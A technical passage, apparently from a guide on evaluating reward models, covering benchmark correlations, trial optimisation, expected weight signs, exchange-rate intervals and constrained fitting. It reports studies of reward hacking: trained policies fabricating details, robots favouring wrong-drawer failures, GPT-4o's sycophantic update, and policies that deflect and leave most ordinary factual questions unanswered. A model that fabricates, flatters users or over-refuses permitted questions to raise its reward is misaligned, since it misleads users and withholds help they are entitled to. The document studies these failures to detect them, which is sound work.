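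Whether a reward model learns the wrong cue also depends partly on chance. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds with deliberate confounding. In some of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the ripples settle whenever it stops. Because the recorded agents usually stopped at the goal, a reward model can mistake still water for success. With five random seeds per method, the methods differed mainly in how often the reward model made this kind of mistake. A successful trial is therefore evidence only about the reward model tested, and a retrained copy needs its own trial.

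### Benchmark scores and trained language models

Teams that train language models also use public benchmarks, which report a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of prompts and replies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly measures how often a model ranks the one correct reply above three wrong ones, and compares these scores with results in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n replies to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of replies selected from 16. The scores were much less predictive in reinforcement learning, which was tested with 17 of the models. They distinguished the worst reward models from the rest, but all those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward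 model and the policy started from different language models, even if the reward model's benchmark score was among the highest.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained each of four small language models against 13 reward models, using a separate reward model to represent people's true preferences. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They attribute this partly to errors that do no harm. If the reward model ranks a bad reply above a good one but still scores it below the policy's current average, training generally won't make the bad reply more common. A version of accuracy that ignores such errors usually predicted improvement better, though still weakly.

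Other recent papers report similar results. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar benchmark scores. The language model trained with the first kept improving, while the language model trained with the second collapsed even as its reward rose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation matters more than its benchmark score. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between scores on three benchmarks and performance in reinforcement learning. These correlations are weak evidence, because their exact values are what a ranking of only six models would produce.

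The most likely reason selection and training differ is that selection only chooses among replies the original language model already writes, whereas training changes what the model writes.

### Advantage signs

Reward errors can also become more common as training changes the replies. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm samples several replies to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each reply's reward to get that reply's advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

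Of the sound, careless and padded replies in the earlier example, only the sound one scores above average under the true reward, and only the padded one does under either faulty reward. Both faulty rewards would therefore train the language model towards padding, although only one has a weight with the wrong sign.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracked wrong advantage signs while training language models to summarise posts. A larger model supplied the "true" signs. During ordinary training, the share of wrong signs grew, and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries fell towards 50%. They also derive a measure of how fragile a sign is. If the reward head is linear, the smallest change in its weights that flips a reply's advantage sign has length

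|A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the advantage, h is the list of activations for the reply and h̄ is their average over the replies to that prompt. Their training method gives less weight to replies with fragile signs and reverses the update for the most fragile. With a model of one billion parameters, the share of summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 21% to 60%. With another model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method made no difference (66% against 67%).

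A reviewer could compute this measure on a sample of replies without training a model. It would show where small changes to the reward head matter, but not whether the reward is right. If false statements consistently got credit in the comparisons for the effect of useful points, the reward model would learn the wrong sign for them, and small changes to the head could be very unlikely to flip it.

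### Running a trial

Trial optimisation is a more direct way to find such errors. The team optimises behaviour against the reward model before release and examines the result.

Best-of-n selection is the cheapest version because it needs no training. If attributes and rewards are roughly normally distributed across replies, choosing the best of n changes the average of an attribute by

m × Cov(attribute, reward) / SD(reward)

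where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, or 1.77 for n = 16. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 useful points and 0.5 false statements. Selecting the best of 16 then changes the average number of false statements per reply as follows.

| Reward | Correlation of 0.5 between the attributes | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.24 | +0.07 |
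| Reward with sign error | +0.50 | +0.73 |
| Reward with implausible tradeoff | +0.43 | +0.70 |

Selection exposes both faulty rewards but hardly distinguishes between them. The second column also shows that, at a correlation of 0.8, even the true reward selects replies with slightly more false statements, because those replies contain enough useful points to outweigh them. If a bad attribute increases, a judge should therefore compare the selected replies with ordinary ones before the team concludes that the reward is wrong.

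Light training follows a similar rule, which Luo and colleagues derive for types of outcome. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the policy's overall average. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures should therefore have become more common, and they did, by 10.2 and 10.9 percentage points respectively. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

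The check requires someone to label and score 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, whereas a single training run took 5,040 attempts. It correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The right comparison depends on the task. When the robot had to stack one of two cubes, it chose by position, so each wrong stack took the place of a correct one. In that task, wrong stacks could become more common only if they outscored correct ones. In the one arrangement where they did, training raised their share from 20% to 69%.

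A training run takes more compute but can reach behaviour that the original policy rarely or never produces. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, 2,000 steps with the one-billion-parameter model took about four hours on eight GPUs, and larger models needed much more compute. After training, the team should read the replies with the highest rewards. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, which is easy to spot once training has made such replies common. If the trained policy is bad, the team can repeat Tien and colleagues' check of whether the reward model scores it above a policy known to be better.

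The policy in a trial should be trained from scratch. Some teams train the reward model and a policy together, collecting new comparisons from the policy as it improves, and then judge the reward by how well that policy behaves. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, instead froze the finished reward and trained a new policy on it. In HalfCheetah, training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons made it better but made the new policies worse. They think this is probably because the longer-trained policy mostly produced good behaviour, so the reward model learned little about the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with. In a small two-room world, averaging five reward models eliminated such failures. Longer training of the original policy caused no clear harm in the small worlds, and they caution that their results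 may not carry over to larger systems. A team that plans to reuse a reward on a new language model should still test it on that model, especially given the drop that *RewardBench 2* found when the reward model and the language model had different origins.

### When a trial is too weak

A trial can miss errors on outcomes that the starting policy rarely produces. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a single prompt. If the learned and true rewards differ only on sufficiently rare outputs, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. How rare the outputs must be depends exponentially on the length of training, so a short trial can miss an error that the policy would exploit in a longer run.

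Selection is even weaker. If one reply in 10,000 exploits an error, 16 samples for each of 1,000 prompts will contain one or two such replies on average. These may be selected, but they will barely change average quality. Sorting all 16,000 replies by reward gives a reviewer a better chance of finding them, as long as rewards are comparable across prompts.

KL divergence gives a rough comparison of how far selection and training shift a model's replies. Best-of-16 selection produces a divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. In one of Ono and colleagues' comparisons, true reward under ordinary training peaked at a divergence of about 100. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward. Even so, a reward model can pass a best-of-16 test and fail late in training. The trial run should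 therefore be at least as long as the real one, with a KL penalty no stronger. Otherwise, the team should stop the real run at the divergence reached in the trial.

### Measuring the right outcome

Even a strong trial optimisation misses a fault if nobody measures the behaviour that went wrong. In Luo and colleagues' simulated drawer task, someone who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise and approved the reward. The problem also occurred on a physical robot, where training on Robometer's scores raised successes from 10.8% to 17.5% of trials and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

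Something similar happened in ChatGPT after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. This looks like an implausible tradeoff in which users' approval counted for too much, although OpenAI gives no weights and had changed several things at once.

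OpenAI could examine the finished model before release, which is more than a trial run provides. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The user test and the new reward signal both relied on users' approval, which a flattering model can earn. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations and will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the test metrics look good.

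### Judging a reward without training on it

Trial runs take a lot of computation, and their results depend on the training algorithm as well as the reward. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, which doesn't require training on the candidate reward. They treat the preferred outcomes in the comparisons as coming from an expert and the rejected ones as coming from a weaker policy. Their method first imitates the weaker policy, then moves it towards the expert in steps. In theory each step improves the policy, which gives a series of policies in a known order of quality. The candidate reward is then used to score behaviour sampled from each policy. The coefficient is the rank correlation between the known order and the order given by these scores, averaged over starting points,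 so 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

In HalfCheetah, the true reward got a coefficient of 0.99. A small bonus for keeping the body at a certain height lowered it to 0.75, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.52. A random reward got −0.93. An existing measure that only compares preferred with rejected behaviour gave a perfect 1.0 to the true reward and to both versions with a bonus. The same series of policies can also test any number of candidate rewards, so most of the work is needed only once per dataset.

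Wang and colleagues tested the coefficient on two simulated tasks, not on language models. The coefficient assumes that the preferred outcomes come from an optimal policy, and the guaranteed order no longer holds when there are too few comparisons to estimate the expert's values well. They also note that a high score certifies a reward only within the range of behaviour the comparisons cover. The feeding robot's reward could therefore score well, because policies between the weaker one and the expert would seldom put the spoon behind the person's head.

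## Comparing weights and exchange rates with stated expectations

Reading a reward's weights takes far fewer resources than trial optimisation, so it is a sensible first check after fitting. It can also distinguish reward models with the same held-out accuracy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, one built on the language model Qwen and one on Llama, that each agreed with 79.8% of held-out comparisons. On questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, the Qwen-based reward scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama-based reward gave invented details no such bonus on replies from the Qwen starting model. Policies trained on the Qwen-based reward then made up details in 97% to 100% of tests. Policies trained on the Llama-based reward did so in 17% to 30%, but they had learned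 to deflect and left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

If a team had written down that inventing details must lower the score, it could have rejected the Qwen-based reward before using it for training.

### Writing the expectations first

The sheet should list an expected sign for each attribute, an acceptable range for the most important exchange rates, and the names of the people who set them. For the running example, it might look like this.

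| Item | Expectation | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Useful points | Positive | Product team |
| False statements | Negative | Product team |
| Length of reply | None | – |
| Useful points that offset one false statement | 2 to 6 | Three subject editors |

The true reward, with weights of +0.4 and −1.2, has an exchange rate of 3 and passes. The reward with weights of +0.6 and −0.05 has the correct signs but an exchange rate of 0.08, so it fails only the check in the last row.

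Economists have for years compared fitted weights with expectations in discrete choice experiments. People choose between imaginary options described by a few attributes, and the analyst fits weights to their choices much as a developer fits a linear reward. The analyst then checks the signs of the weights as a test of theoretical validity, which *Household preferences and willingness to pay for health insurance in Kampala City* defines as agreement with expectations. Its example is the insurance premium, whose coefficient should be negative because nobody wants to pay more for the same thing.

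Seghieri, Mengoni and Nuti (2013), in *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting*, asked 3,263 people in Tuscany to choose between visits to a doctor that differed in waiting time, diagnostic facilities and who would see the patient. The researchers expected a negative coefficient on waiting time and a positive one on facilities, and stated no expectation about who would see the patient. Leaving an expectation blank is useful because it stops anyone from later counting whatever sign appears as a success. Expectations can also cover how value changes between the levels of an attribute. In *Mode and Frame Matter*, the coefficients matched the stated hypotheses except in one of four survey groups, where the value of car parking didn't rise steadily from level to level.

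The best time to write the sheet is when the team designs the comparisons. For example, *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* used design software with a tiny starting value for each coefficient, −0.00001 for costs and +0.00001 for benefits, so the expected signs were recorded before anyone answered a question.

Expectations written after the fit are much less useful, because people can explain almost any sign. A positive weight on reply length can be attributed to judges liking thoroughness, and a negative one to their liking brevity. The economists Kennedy describes spent a seminar explaining a sign that came from a software error. Ranges are even easier to rationalise. Someone who would have written "at least 2" the day before may, after seeing that 0.7 useful points offset a false statement, decide that readers spot most errors.

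The sheet should be open to revision, since some surprising signs are correct. For example, a negative weight on the number of claims is right if the model already includes the number of correct claims. Wang, Du and colleagues froze their hypotheses, measures and decision rules before each experiment, then logged every later change along with what they knew when they made it. With a log like this, a reviewer can see which expectations changed after the results came in.

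### When people disagree about the expectations

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among the stakeholders in a self-driving car's reward, and note that their values vary by region. A team should record each group's range separately. If the ranges overlap, it can choose a rate that falls within all of them. If one group would accept 2 to 4 useful points per false statement and another 5 to 10, no single rate satisfies both, and averaging them would hide the conflict from whoever approves the model. Knox and colleagues suggest separate rewards for different settings, or one reward that takes the setting as an input. Failing that, someone with the authority has to choose, and the sheet should name that person and record the objections.

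When people disagree about a sign, the attribute is often too broad. For example, some people want refusals to raise the score and others want them to lower it, but most would agree once the team separates refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones.

Some tradeoffs already have an official figure. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes a one-in-a-million reduction in someone's risk of death worth $11.60. Knox and colleagues propose using such figures to express a whole driving reward in money. Where no official figure exists, *Utility Engineering* suggests a citizen assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent the public. Its own assembly was synthetic, built from profiles sampled from census data, which is convenient for an experiment but doesn't establish that anyone has consented to a tradeoff.

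### Signs and their intervals

Training uses every weight, so a weight with the wrong sign is a fault even if its confidence interval includes zero. The interval helps the team decide how to respond, as these invented results for false statements show.

| Fitted weight | 95% interval | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | −1.5 to −0.7 | Accept the sign and check the exchange rates |
| −0.3 | −0.9 to +0.3 | Collect more comparisons, because the right sign may be luck |
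| +0.2 | −0.4 to +0.8 | Reject the weight and collect more comparisons |
| +0.4 | +0.2 to +0.6 | Reject the weight and look for reversed coding, bad labels or a missing attribute |

In the last row, forcing the weight to be negative during fitting would remove the symptom without explaining it.

Passing the sign check is modest evidence when the sheet has few entries. With three expected signs, a reward with random, independent signs would pass one time in eight.

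### Ratios and their intervals

Discrete choice studies turn coefficients into exchange rates by dividing one by another. If the denominator is the coefficient on price, the result is called willingness to pay. Seghieri and colleagues divided by the coefficient on waiting time instead, and found that people would wait 207 minutes longer to see their own doctor than to see another doctor in the same practice, with a 95% interval of 196.5 to 219.5.

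That figure is hard to reproduce from the published coefficients because of how they are coded and rounded. The coefficients for the three kinds of provider sum to zero, so +0.611 for one's own doctor and +0.100 for a care team imply −0.711 for another doctor. The gap between the two doctors is therefore 1.322. Dividing this by the published waiting coefficient, −0.006 per minute, gives a magnitude of 220 minutes, just outside the reported interval. The discrepancy comes entirely from rounding, since the unrounded coefficient must be about −0.0064. Overlooking the coding and dividing 0.611 by 0.0064 would give 96 minutes, less than half the right answer. The longest wait in the survey was 180 minutes, so even the correct figure extrapolates beyond the waits people considered.

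A small denominator magnifies every error in it, and a denominator that might be zero leaves the ratio without an upper limit. Let a and b be the sizes of the weights on false statements and useful points, with standard errors s_a and s_b. If the errors are independent, the data are compatible with any exchange rate θ for which

|a − θb| ≤ 1.96 × √(s_a² + θ²s_b²)

Statisticians call this Fieller's method. The more common delta method, which the Kampala study used, approximates the ratio with a straight line near the estimate and always gives a symmetric interval. The table compares the two methods for weights of −1.2 and +0.4, with s_a at 0.2.

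| Standard error of the weight on useful points | Delta method | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 to 4.2 | 1.9 to 4.5 |
| 0.18 | 0.2 to 5.8 | 1.4 to 25.6 |
| 0.25 | −0.8 to 6.8 | Anything above 1.2, or below −13 |

The methods agree when the denominator is eight standard errors from zero. In the second row, the weight on useful points is still statistically significant, but the delta method doesn't show that offsetting a false statement could take 25 useful points. In the third row, the data are consistent with useful points being worth nothing, in which case no number of them would offset a false statement.

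A bootstrap that refits both weights on every draw also handles correlated errors. Seghieri and colleagues used 2,000 draws. The team should report percentiles of the resulting ratios rather than their mean, because a few draws with a denominator near zero can make the mean arbitrarily large in either direction.

Turning the ratio upside down often helps, because the better-determined weight then becomes the denominator. In the third row, one useful point offsets between −0.08 and +0.82 false statements, an interval with two ends that plainly includes zero. Another remedy is not to divide at all. A rate between 2 and 6 means that

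w_false + 2w_useful ≤ 0 and w_false + 6w_useful ≥ 0

and a team can count the share of bootstrap draws in which both hold. A reward with both signs reversed has the same ratio as the correct one, but it fails both conditions.

Sometimes a team should report no ratio. Wang, Du and colleagues measured how much of a policy's gain in reward was real by dividing one gain by another, and made it a rule not to compute the ratio when the denominator was below 0.25 standard deviations. A reward team can put a similar minimum on its sheet.

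### Driving rewards that favour a crash

A reward may have too many terms to judge by reading the weights. Knox and colleagues therefore score a few whole outcomes whose correct order is obvious. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied the rewards of 10 in detail, usually with help from the rewards' designers.

Knox and colleagues first compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays safely parked. They could calculate this for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those scored the crash higher. One of the seven was for the driving simulator CARLA. As they describe it, this reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 500 points for progress and loses at most 0.00002 for damage,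 while the parked car earns nothing. The sign on damage is correct, but the penalty for the worst possible damage offsets only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

The two rewards that passed then faced a stricter test. Most people would accept some small risk of a crash in order to travel, so Knox and colleagues asked what risk each reward would accept. Write G for the total reward of an outcome. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when

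G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a crash earns −100, staying parked 0 and a successful 10 km trip +50, and a crashed trip covers 5 km. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 50p − 100(1 − p) = 0, so p = 2/3. That means two successful trips for every crash, or one crash per 25 km. Any policy that crashes less often earns more by driving than by staying parked. To move this break-even point to a standard of one crash per 500,000 km, a crash would have to earn about −2.5 million.

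Knox and colleagues compared the results with police-reported collisions among American drivers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a policy would have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimated such drivers do. That estimate is rough, because they multiplied the crash rate of all drivers of that age by 37, but no plausible correction would explain a 2,000-fold difference. The comparison isn't fair for one of the nine rewards, which was for a racing video game.

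An agent that loses millions of points for each crash may learn not to move at all, and a designer might defend a low penalty as a way to avoid this. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem but recommend starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as driving improves, because the final reward should describe what people want rather than what an untrained agent can achieve.

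Their other six checks look at how the reward was built. Failing either of the first two below counts as a fault, and failing any of the rest counts as a warning.

| What to look for | Finding or example in driving |
|---|---|
| Rewards for behaviour that usually helps, instead of for outcomes | Present in 13 of the 19 publications, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane |
| Loopholes that trained policies exploit | No blatant cases, but one car always tried to stay in the centre of the track |
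| Missing attributes | Rewarding progress but not comfort permits violent acceleration |
| Redundant attributes | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both count damage to the car |
| Tuning the reward until the policy looks good | All eight teams that described their process had done it |
| An incomplete description | Only 1 of the 10 papers described its reward and task thoroughly |

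People designed all these rewards by hand. Knox and colleagues recommend applying the same checks to learned rewards as a partial evaluation, because evaluators usually have no true reward to compare them with.

The two tests carry over well in one respect. Comparisons leave the level and scale of a reward open, but shifting or rescaling all the totals doesn't change the indifference point, (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)). However, when judges compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to every second's reward changes none of the comparisons, so the data can't determine the constant. A car that waits for ten minutes collects it 600 times, while a car that crashes after five minutes collects it only 300 times, so the constant can change which outcome has the higher total. A learned reward's indifference point also doesn't measure the judges' attitude to risk unless they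 compared gambles. It still matters, because the training algorithm maximises expected reward and will accept the level of risk that the formula implies.

### Regressing scores on labelled features

A neural reward model has no named weights to read, but a team can estimate some. It labels a large set of replies for the features on its sheet, scores them with the reward model and regresses the scores on the labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL* (short for Systematic Error Analysis for Value Alignment), did this for an open reward model with 435 million parameters, using both replies in each of 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had published. Their model was

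score = constant for the pair + sum of (weight × feature) + error

Because each pair has its own constant, the weights depend only on differences within pairs. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the replies for two "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn by accident. Revel and colleagues ran the regression on the finished model and on an earlier version not yet trained on Anthropic's comparisons.

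| Feature | Weight in the earlier version | Weight in the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Breaks privacy | +0.50 | −1.10 |
| Eloquent | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Coherent | +0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Training corrected the signs on harmlessness and privacy, but it also turned the weight on coherence negative and left the weight on honesty negative. The standard errors are all below 0.04, so chance does not explain these signs. Revel and colleagues had classed coherence and honesty as spoilers, so the two negative signs did not violate any expectation stated in the study. They call for setting testable objectives in advance.

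The two negative weights don't prove that the reward model penalizes honesty. The regression holds helpfulness and harmlessness fixed, and a dishonest reply that GPT-4 Turbo still labelled helpful may be unusual in other ways. The people who made the original choices picked coherent and honest replies slightly more often than the alternatives. The labels are another source of error. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models label 1% of the data. Those models largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness and coherence, but their labels for sentiment and eloquence were in some cases uncorrelated with its labels. Errors in those labels can distort the weights on features that tend to occur with eloquence. The regression also dropped features with a variance inflation factor above 5, which can shift their effects onto the remaining features. A surprising regression weight is therefore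 a reason to rewrite some replies and test that attribute alone.

The same numbers give exchange rates. The weight on breaking someone's privacy is 1.02 times the weight on helpfulness, with an interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.08 if the two errors are independent. Becoming helpful therefore just about offsets a breach of privacy when harmlessness is held fixed. If the breach also makes the reply harmful, the total penalty is 3.19, or three times the value of being helpful. A team should decide which of these two quantities its expected range refers to before it sees either.

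### Finding the point of indifference

An exchange rate can also come from varying two quantities until they balance. Researchers have done this mainly with general language models, by asking them to choose. To get its rates between lives in different countries, *Utility Engineering* fitted a curve to the value that a model's choices implied for N units of each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Setting two such curves equal gives the exchange rate. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth the same as one in Japan. With logarithmic curves, the rate is constant only if both goods have the same slope a. Otherwise, a single published rate holds for only one quantity. For example, if X has a slope of 1, Y has a slope of 0.5 and their values of b are equal, one unit of X is worth one of Y, but ten units of X are worth a hundred of Y.

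Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, had six language models decide for a user whether to accept money for an inconvenience. They varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000, fitted a logistic curve to the answers and defined the price of the inconvenience as the payment a model had a 50% chance of accepting. The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

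Bootstrapping made each price look precise because it measured only how much the answers to one prompt varied. GPT-4o's price was €5.32, with a standard deviation of €0.30, but it fell to €2.49 when the request was put in the first person and rose to €10.88 when the prompt was translated into Dutch. Llama 3.3's price was €0.96 in English, but in Chinese it did not accept even €1,000. The fitted curve can also hide strange behaviour away from its midpoint. For example, most of the models rejected free money in at least one scenario. Anyone using this method should plot the raw answers before trusting the price.

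Forced choices cause further problems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the main pattern in the country exchange rates did not replicate when indifference was an allowed answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 language models a neutral option, and they used it in 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences. But a neutral option can also be a way to avoid a hard choice. Seghieri and colleagues left "neither" out of their discrete choice study because their pilot suggested that many people would use it that way. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that language also matters, as translating 18 moral dilemmas into English reversed two to six of each model's choices.

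Reward models are easier to test this way because they return a number, so no forced choice is needed. A team can score a reply with three useful points, add one false statement, and then add useful points until the score recovers. If it recovers between the third and fourth added point, the exchange rate on that prompt is between 3 and 4 useful points per false statement. Because the team sets both quantities itself, confounding in the old comparisons doesn't affect the estimate as it can in a regression. The wording of the additions can still affect the score, so the team should repeat the test with several phrasings and report the spread across them, which will often be wider than any interval from a single wording.

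### What an average rate conceals

Suppose a regression across all prompts gives the average weights in the last row below.

| Prompts | Share of data | Useful points | False statements | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 80% | +0.40 | −1.20 | 3 |
| Medical questions | 20% | +0.50 | +0.20 | Sign error |
| All | 100% | +0.42 | −0.92 | 2.2 |

The average meets every expectation on the sheet, including the range of 2 to 6, even though false statements raise the score on one question in five, and on the subject where they may do the most harm. The remedy is to name the important groups of prompts in advance and estimate the weights separately for each. Seghieri and colleagues did this with groups of people and found that those with a chronic illness cared more than others about seeing their own doctor and less about access to a care team, so a policy based on the average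 would have suited them badly.

Exchange rates can also change with the replies used to measure them. The Llama-based reward model in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* gave invented details no bonus on the Qwen starting model's replies. After the Qwen model had trained against it, the same reward model, with unchanged parameters, scored invented details in the new replies about half a standard deviation below honest uncertainty. A team that runs a trial optimisation should therefore estimate the exchange rates again on the trained policy's replies and compare them with the same sheet.

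## Fitting with sign and monotonicity constraints

A team can also build its expectations into the fit by fitting the reward twice, once without constraints and once with the weight on false statements constrained to be at most zero. A large difference between the two fits suggests a problem in the comparison data. The team can also train on the constrained reward, which guarantees that this weight is not positive but may hide whatever made the unconstrained fit wrong.

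### Measuring the conflict with an expected sign

We compare the unrestricted and restricted fits by log-likelihood, the negative of the training loss summed over all comparisons. Values nearer zero mean a better fit, and the restricted fit can never be better than the unrestricted one. If the unrestricted fit gives false statements a negative weight, the restriction changes nothing. If that weight is positive, the restricted fit of a linear reward sets it to zero and adjusts the other weights to compensate.

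A Bradley-Terry reward is a binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, so the likelihood-ratio test that economists use on choice data also works here. The team doubles the difference in log-likelihood between the constrained and unconstrained fits and compares the result with 2.71 for one restriction at the 5% level.

That threshold comes from the hardest case the expectation allows, a true weight of exactly zero. The free estimate is then negative in half of all datasets, and the difference is 0. In the other half, twice the difference behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. For a 5% false alarm rate across all datasets, the team needs the value that this square exceeds 10% of the time, which is 1.645², or 2.71. The more familiar 3.84 would give false alarms only 2.5% of the time. *A note on the asymptotic distribution of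 the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (2025) traces the half-and-half result to work by Chernoff in 1954.

Suppose the free fit has a log-likelihood of −412.3 and the restricted fit −412.6. Twice the difference is 0.6, and a true weight of zero would produce a value at least that large in 22% of datasets. The judges' choices are only 1.35 times as probable under the free fit as under the restricted fit, so the comparisons contain almost no evidence against the expected sign. If the restricted fit's log-likelihood is instead −417.0, twice the difference is 9.4, and a true weight of zero would produce a value at least that large in about one dataset in a thousand. The choices are then 110 times as probable under the free fit, and the team should examine the labels, the definitions of the attributes and the expectation itself, in line with Kennedy's view that a wrong sign points to a fault in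 the model.

A difference of zero doesn't mean that the comparisons support the expected sign. To measure that support, the team can impose the wrong sign and see how much worse the fit becomes. Neither test detects confounding.

The same test works for exchange rates, such as the earlier minimum of 2 useful points per false statement (w_false + 2w_useful ≤ 0). If the free fit gives w_useful = +0.6 and w_false = −0.05, the drop in log-likelihood when the constraint is imposed shows whether the comparisons support such a small penalty for a false statement.

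Testing several restrictions at once requires a different threshold. *The asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic* (2025) warns that the half-and-half result fails when a second parameter is on its boundary, even if nobody is testing that parameter. With two expected signs, the 5% threshold is 4.23 if the estimated weights are uncorrelated. The threshold is 3.10 for useful points and false statements that correlate at 0.95 in the data, because fixing one wrong weight at zero often corrects the other. It is 4.98 for two attributes with the same correlation and the same expected sign.

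*Adaptive Critical Value for Constrained Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2018) avoids calculating these mixtures by choosing the threshold from the data. To use this method here, the team would count the weights that the restricted fit sets to zero and use the ordinary threshold for that number, 3.84 for one and 5.99 for two. This is slightly conservative but easy to do. All these thresholds assume that the choice model is correct. *Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters* (2026) extends the theory to quasi-likelihoods, which relax that assumption, and describes how to approximate the thresholds.

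### Hard bounds and priors

A team that wants to keep the restriction can impose it as a hard bound or through a prior. With a hard bound, the fitting program resets a weight to zero whenever a step would move it past zero. For numerical ratings, this method is called non-negative least squares. Kitch and Shah (2026) report in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that the method does at least as well in practice as unrestricted regression when the true preferences are linear and rise with every attribute.

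A prior is a probability distribution that the team chooses for the weights before fitting. If a weight should be positive, a log-normal or Gamma prior rules out the wrong sign because it puts no probability below zero. Analysts of choice data often use a log-normal distribution for people's sensitivity to price.

The table shows both methods applied to three of the previous section's invented results for false statements. Under the prior, all negative weights are equally likely and positive weights are ruled out.

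| Free weight (95% interval) | Twice the difference in log-likelihood | Weight with hard bound | Average weight with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (−0.9 to +0.3) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.39 |
| +0.2 (−0.4 to +0.8) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.18 |
| +0.4 (+0.2 to +0.6) | 15.4 | 0 | −0.02 |

The hard bound leaves an exact zero, which a reviewer can spot, but the prior leaves a negative weight that looks ordinary. In the second row, the −0.18 comes from the prior and the width of the interval, since the comparisons alone slightly favoured a positive weight. A team that uses a prior should therefore save the free fit and show it to the reviewer.

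Some current reward models for text also restrict signs, but not the signs of named attributes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual reward head with a sum of learned factors. Both the factors and their weights have Gamma priors, so each factor can only raise the score. Duan, Rong and colleagues aim for a sparse reward that relies less on spurious cues such as length, and they report less over-optimisation than with standard reward models. However, training determines what each factor represents. A factor that raises the score for confidently stated fabrications would satisfy the restriction, so a reviewer still has to test whether false statements raise or lower the score.

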